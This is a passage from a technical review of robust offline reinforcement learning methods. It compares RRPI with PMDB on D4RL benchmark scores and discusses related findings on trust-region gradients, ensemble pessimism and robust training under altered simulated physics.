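Researchers have examined trust-region methods more closely than RRPI. In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) tested the two best-known ones, TRPO and PPO, on simulated robots. They compared gradients estimated from about 2,000 state-action pairs, a typical number, with a gradient estimated from ten million. The smaller-sample estimates correlated poorly with the larger one, and sometimes not at all or negatively, even while the policies kept improving. On Walker2d, the value networks fitted their training targets well, but their predictions of the true returns were off by around 50%.

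Ilyas and colleagues also measured whether steps that raised the surrogate raised the true reward. These steps usually did so early in training but often lowered the reward later. With far more samples, TRPO's surrogate matched the true reward much better, which suggests that sampling error caused most of its mismatch. PPO's steps still often lowered the reward even with the extra samples, so more data alone would not fix its mismatch.

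PPO is meant to keep the ratio between new and old action probabilities within a set range by removing the incentive to move beyond it. Engstrom and colleagues found that the largest ratios consistently exceeded that range. Each update starts at a ratio of 1, where the limit has no effect, so the first gradient step can push the ratio well outside the range. The average KL divergence between successive policies still stayed small.

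They then tested how much of PPO's advantage over TRPO came from details of the code, such as reward scaling and the networks' starting weights.

| | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with the code details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO without the code details | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |

The details mattered more than the choice of algorithm on all three robots. Each figure comes from at least 80 trained policies.

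RRPI also depends on a value network, and an error of 50% would far exceed what the improvement guarantee allows. The results on code details also make it hard to attribute a small gain in score to a theorem, especially when the new method caps Q and the method it is compared with may not.

### RRPI's benchmark scores

Lin and colleagues tested RRPI on D4RL, a standard benchmark for learning from recorded data. For each of three simulated robots, they used six datasets recorded by policies that ranged from random to expert. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert. RRPI's scores are averages over four random seeds.

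The closest competing method was PMDB, from Guo and colleagues. It trains 100 models, draws ten at random for each update and uses the second worst.

| | RRPI | PMDB | Datasets where RRPI leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 77.5 | 81.6 | 1 of 6 |
| Hopper | 97.7 | 96.4 | 5 of 6 |
| Walker2d | 92.0 | 86.5 | 5 of 6 |
| All | 89.1 | 88.2 | 11 of 18 |

RRPI is clearly competitive, but the evidence that it is better than PMDB is weak. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this favourable to RRPI would still occur about 24% of the time. RRPI's higher average also depends on one Walker2d dataset, where it scored 96.4 and PMDB scored 79.9. Without that dataset, both methods average 88.6.

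Changing PMDB's settings can shift its score by more than the gap between PMDB and RRPI. Guo and colleagues used the same settings on every dataset, but when they drew five models instead of ten, PMDB's score on one Walker2d dataset rose from 94.2 to 112.7, above RRPI's 97.5, while its score on a Hopper dataset fell from 106.8 to 90.2. Lin and colleagues do not report RRPI's ensemble size, α or γ, so it is hard to tell how much tuning went into its scores.

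The two methods also share most of their theory. In 2022, Guo and colleagues proved a moving-reference theorem that requires only a partial gain in the surrogate each round. If each PMDB draw were large enough to include every model, and PMDB always used the worst one, its operator would be the same as RRPI's. RRPI's moving-reference theorem is therefore not new either. The earlier proof also avoids one of the gaps in Lin and colleagues' version by showing that every action value rises from round to round and therefore converges.

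### Does choosing the worst model help?

In an ablation (a test that removes one part of a method), Lin and colleagues replaced the worst model with a randomly chosen one. Scores fell on all 18 datasets, by 1.2% to 71.9%, with a median drop of 9.7%. The largest drop was on Hopper with data from a random policy, and the smallest was on HalfCheetah with expert data. The spread between seeds grew on every dataset, by a factor of 1.4 to 33.7.

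This is good evidence that some pessimism about the learned models helps. It doesn't show that the strict worst case is the right amount, and results from PMDB suggest that it isn't. The next table shows how PMDB's scores changed with the rank of the model chosen from each draw of ten, using data from a partly trained policy. The first number in each cell is the score against the adversary in the learned models, and the second is the score in the real simulator.

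| Model chosen | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 91.6 / 106.2 | 33.3 / 82.6 | 63.1 / 70.7 |
| Second worst | 105.2 / 106.8 | 77.2 / 94.2 | 67.3 / 75.6 |
| Third worst | 106.6 / 90.8 | 82.5 / 105.1 | 70.1 / 77.3 |

Choosing the worst model gave a lower simulator score than choosing the second worst on all three robots, though the difference on Hopper was tiny. On Walker2d, choosing the worst model also gave an estimate that was far too low, 33.3 for a policy that scored 82.6. With the third-worst model on Hopper, the estimate meant to be cautious was higher than the simulator score, so it was not a lower bound. The simulator scores in that case varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 17.5.

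Neither of RRPI's experiments tested the KL penalty, since the ablation kept it and changed only the choice of model. Training the same robust method with and without it would show how much the penalty contributes.

### What the scores leave unmeasured

All of RRPI's scores come from the standard simulators. Lin and colleagues suggest that its lead over PMDB reflects better resilience to extreme changes in the dynamics, but they did not change the dynamics in any test. A policy could score well in the standard simulator and badly under the worst learned model, or the reverse.

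They also did not report the robust return J or check whether it rose in every round. Instead, they plotted the policy's Q values and how much the learned models disagreed about the states it reached. Spikes in disagreement coincided with drops in Q. Taking the lowest of several predictions produces this pattern almost automatically, so it shows that the code works as intended but is little evidence of robustness.

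Guo and colleagues came closer to measuring J by tracking each policy's return against PMDB's adversary during training. This return rose almost steadily on Hopper and Walker2d but dipped sharply on HalfCheetah. The dip more likely comes from the approximations than from the adversarial game itself, because they proved that exact updates never lower this return. They describe the dip as normal in a game against an adversary. HalfCheetah was also the robot whose policy moved furthest beyond its data, scoring 75.6 when the best recorded run scored 45.0.

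A similar measurement could be made for RRPI by training an adversary in the learned models against policies saved during training, without a new simulator. A large drop in performance between saved policies would be informative even if the adversary missed the exact worst case.

### Pessimism from ensembles

Offline learning methods often take the lowest prediction from a set of networks as a safeguard. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) studies methods that train several Q networks towards one shared target, such as their minimum or their mean minus one standard deviation. It shows that the resulting estimates can be too high, even though every target includes a deduction for uncertainty.

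This can happen because changing a network's prediction at one input can also change its predictions at others. Suppose the deduction is 0.1 at input X and 1 at input Y, and that lowering the value at Y by 1 raises the network's prediction at X by 0.5. With γ = 0.99, the total deduction at X is 0.1 − 0.495 = −0.395, which is a bonus. Ghasemipour and colleagues found such a bonus in 221 of 1,000 random toy problems with linear value functions. Their alternative trains each network towards its own targets and applies the deduction only at the end, so the deduction cannot become a bonus.

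With shared minimum targets, increasing the ensemble from 4 to 64 networks significantly lowered scores in 7 of 12 D4RL robot settings, while scores with independent targets hardly changed. In harder tasks, where a four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze, shared targets failed completely. Networks with independent targets scored 72.6 and 71.4 on the two largest mazes, compared with 39.6 and 47.5 for an earlier leading method, though the independent networks used settings chosen for each maze.

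RRPI's ensemble consists of transition models, so these results apply to it only by analogy. Lowering a target can never raise another value in a table, but it can in a network, so RRPI's worst-case targets may not produce cautious values everywhere. PMDB is closer to the case Ghasemipour and colleagues studied, because it also takes the minimum of two Q networks. Ghasemipour and colleagues add that many methods do well on the D4RL robot datasets but fail on harder tasks such as the mazes, which Lin and colleagues did not test.

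### Tests under altered physics

In 2019, Mankowitz and colleagues tested robust training more directly by changing the robots' physics. They started with MPO, which already limits the KL divergence of each policy update, and added a KL penalty to the values and a minimum over three versions of the simulator. The policy acted only in the standard version, but each update used the lowest value among the next states that the three versions produced. They evaluated the policy on three other versions not used in training. They did this for nine tasks, with five training runs of 30,000 episodes each.

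| Task | Property changed | Versions used in training | Versions used in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swing up a pendulum | Mass (kg) | 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.5, 1.6, 1.7 |
| Balance a pole on a cart | Pole length (m) | 0.5, 1.9, 2.1 | 2.0, 2.2, 2.3 |
| Run (Cheetah) | Torso length (m) | 0.4, 0.45, 0.5 | 0.3, 0.325, 0.35 |
| Walk (Walker) | Thigh length (m) | 0.225, 0.2375, 0.25 | 0.35, 0.375, 0.4 |

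(The paper is inconsistent about some of these values. Its main text gives test poles of 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 metres, for example.)

The robust version outperformed the ordinary one on all nine tasks. A milder version, which averaged over the three simulators, outperformed the ordinary one on eight tasks but did not outperform the robust version. Mankowitz and colleagues published these scores as charts without exact figures, so the direction of each advantage is clearer than its size.

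Experiments on the pendulum and pole-balancing tasks also tested two simpler explanations for the robust policy's advantage. The robust policy encounters more simulated next states, but giving the ordinary policy three times as many episodes did not help. The robust policy also encounters more varied physics, but an ordinary policy trained in all three versions, with its errors averaged across them, still did much worse. Both results suggest that taking the minimum matters, not just the additional data.

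Mankowitz and colleagues also compared robust training with and without the KL penalty on values. Training with the penalty never did worse on average and did considerably better on some tasks, such as Cheetah. This supports using a KL penalty alongside an adversary, although the version without it still had MPO's limit on each policy update.

Some of the robust policy's advantage depended on the choice of standard simulator. This simulator always used the smallest of the three training values, partly to highlight how well robust policies cope with large changes. With the middle or largest pole length, the ordinary policy did about as well as the robust one. On the pendulum, where even the largest training value was far from the test values, the robust policy still did clearly better.

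The robust policy's performance also depended on which pendulum versions were used in training. Moving the third version closer to the test conditions improved the policy, while training with a 3.5-metre pole, much longer than any in the test, made it worse at balancing. In both cases it still did better than the ordinary policy.
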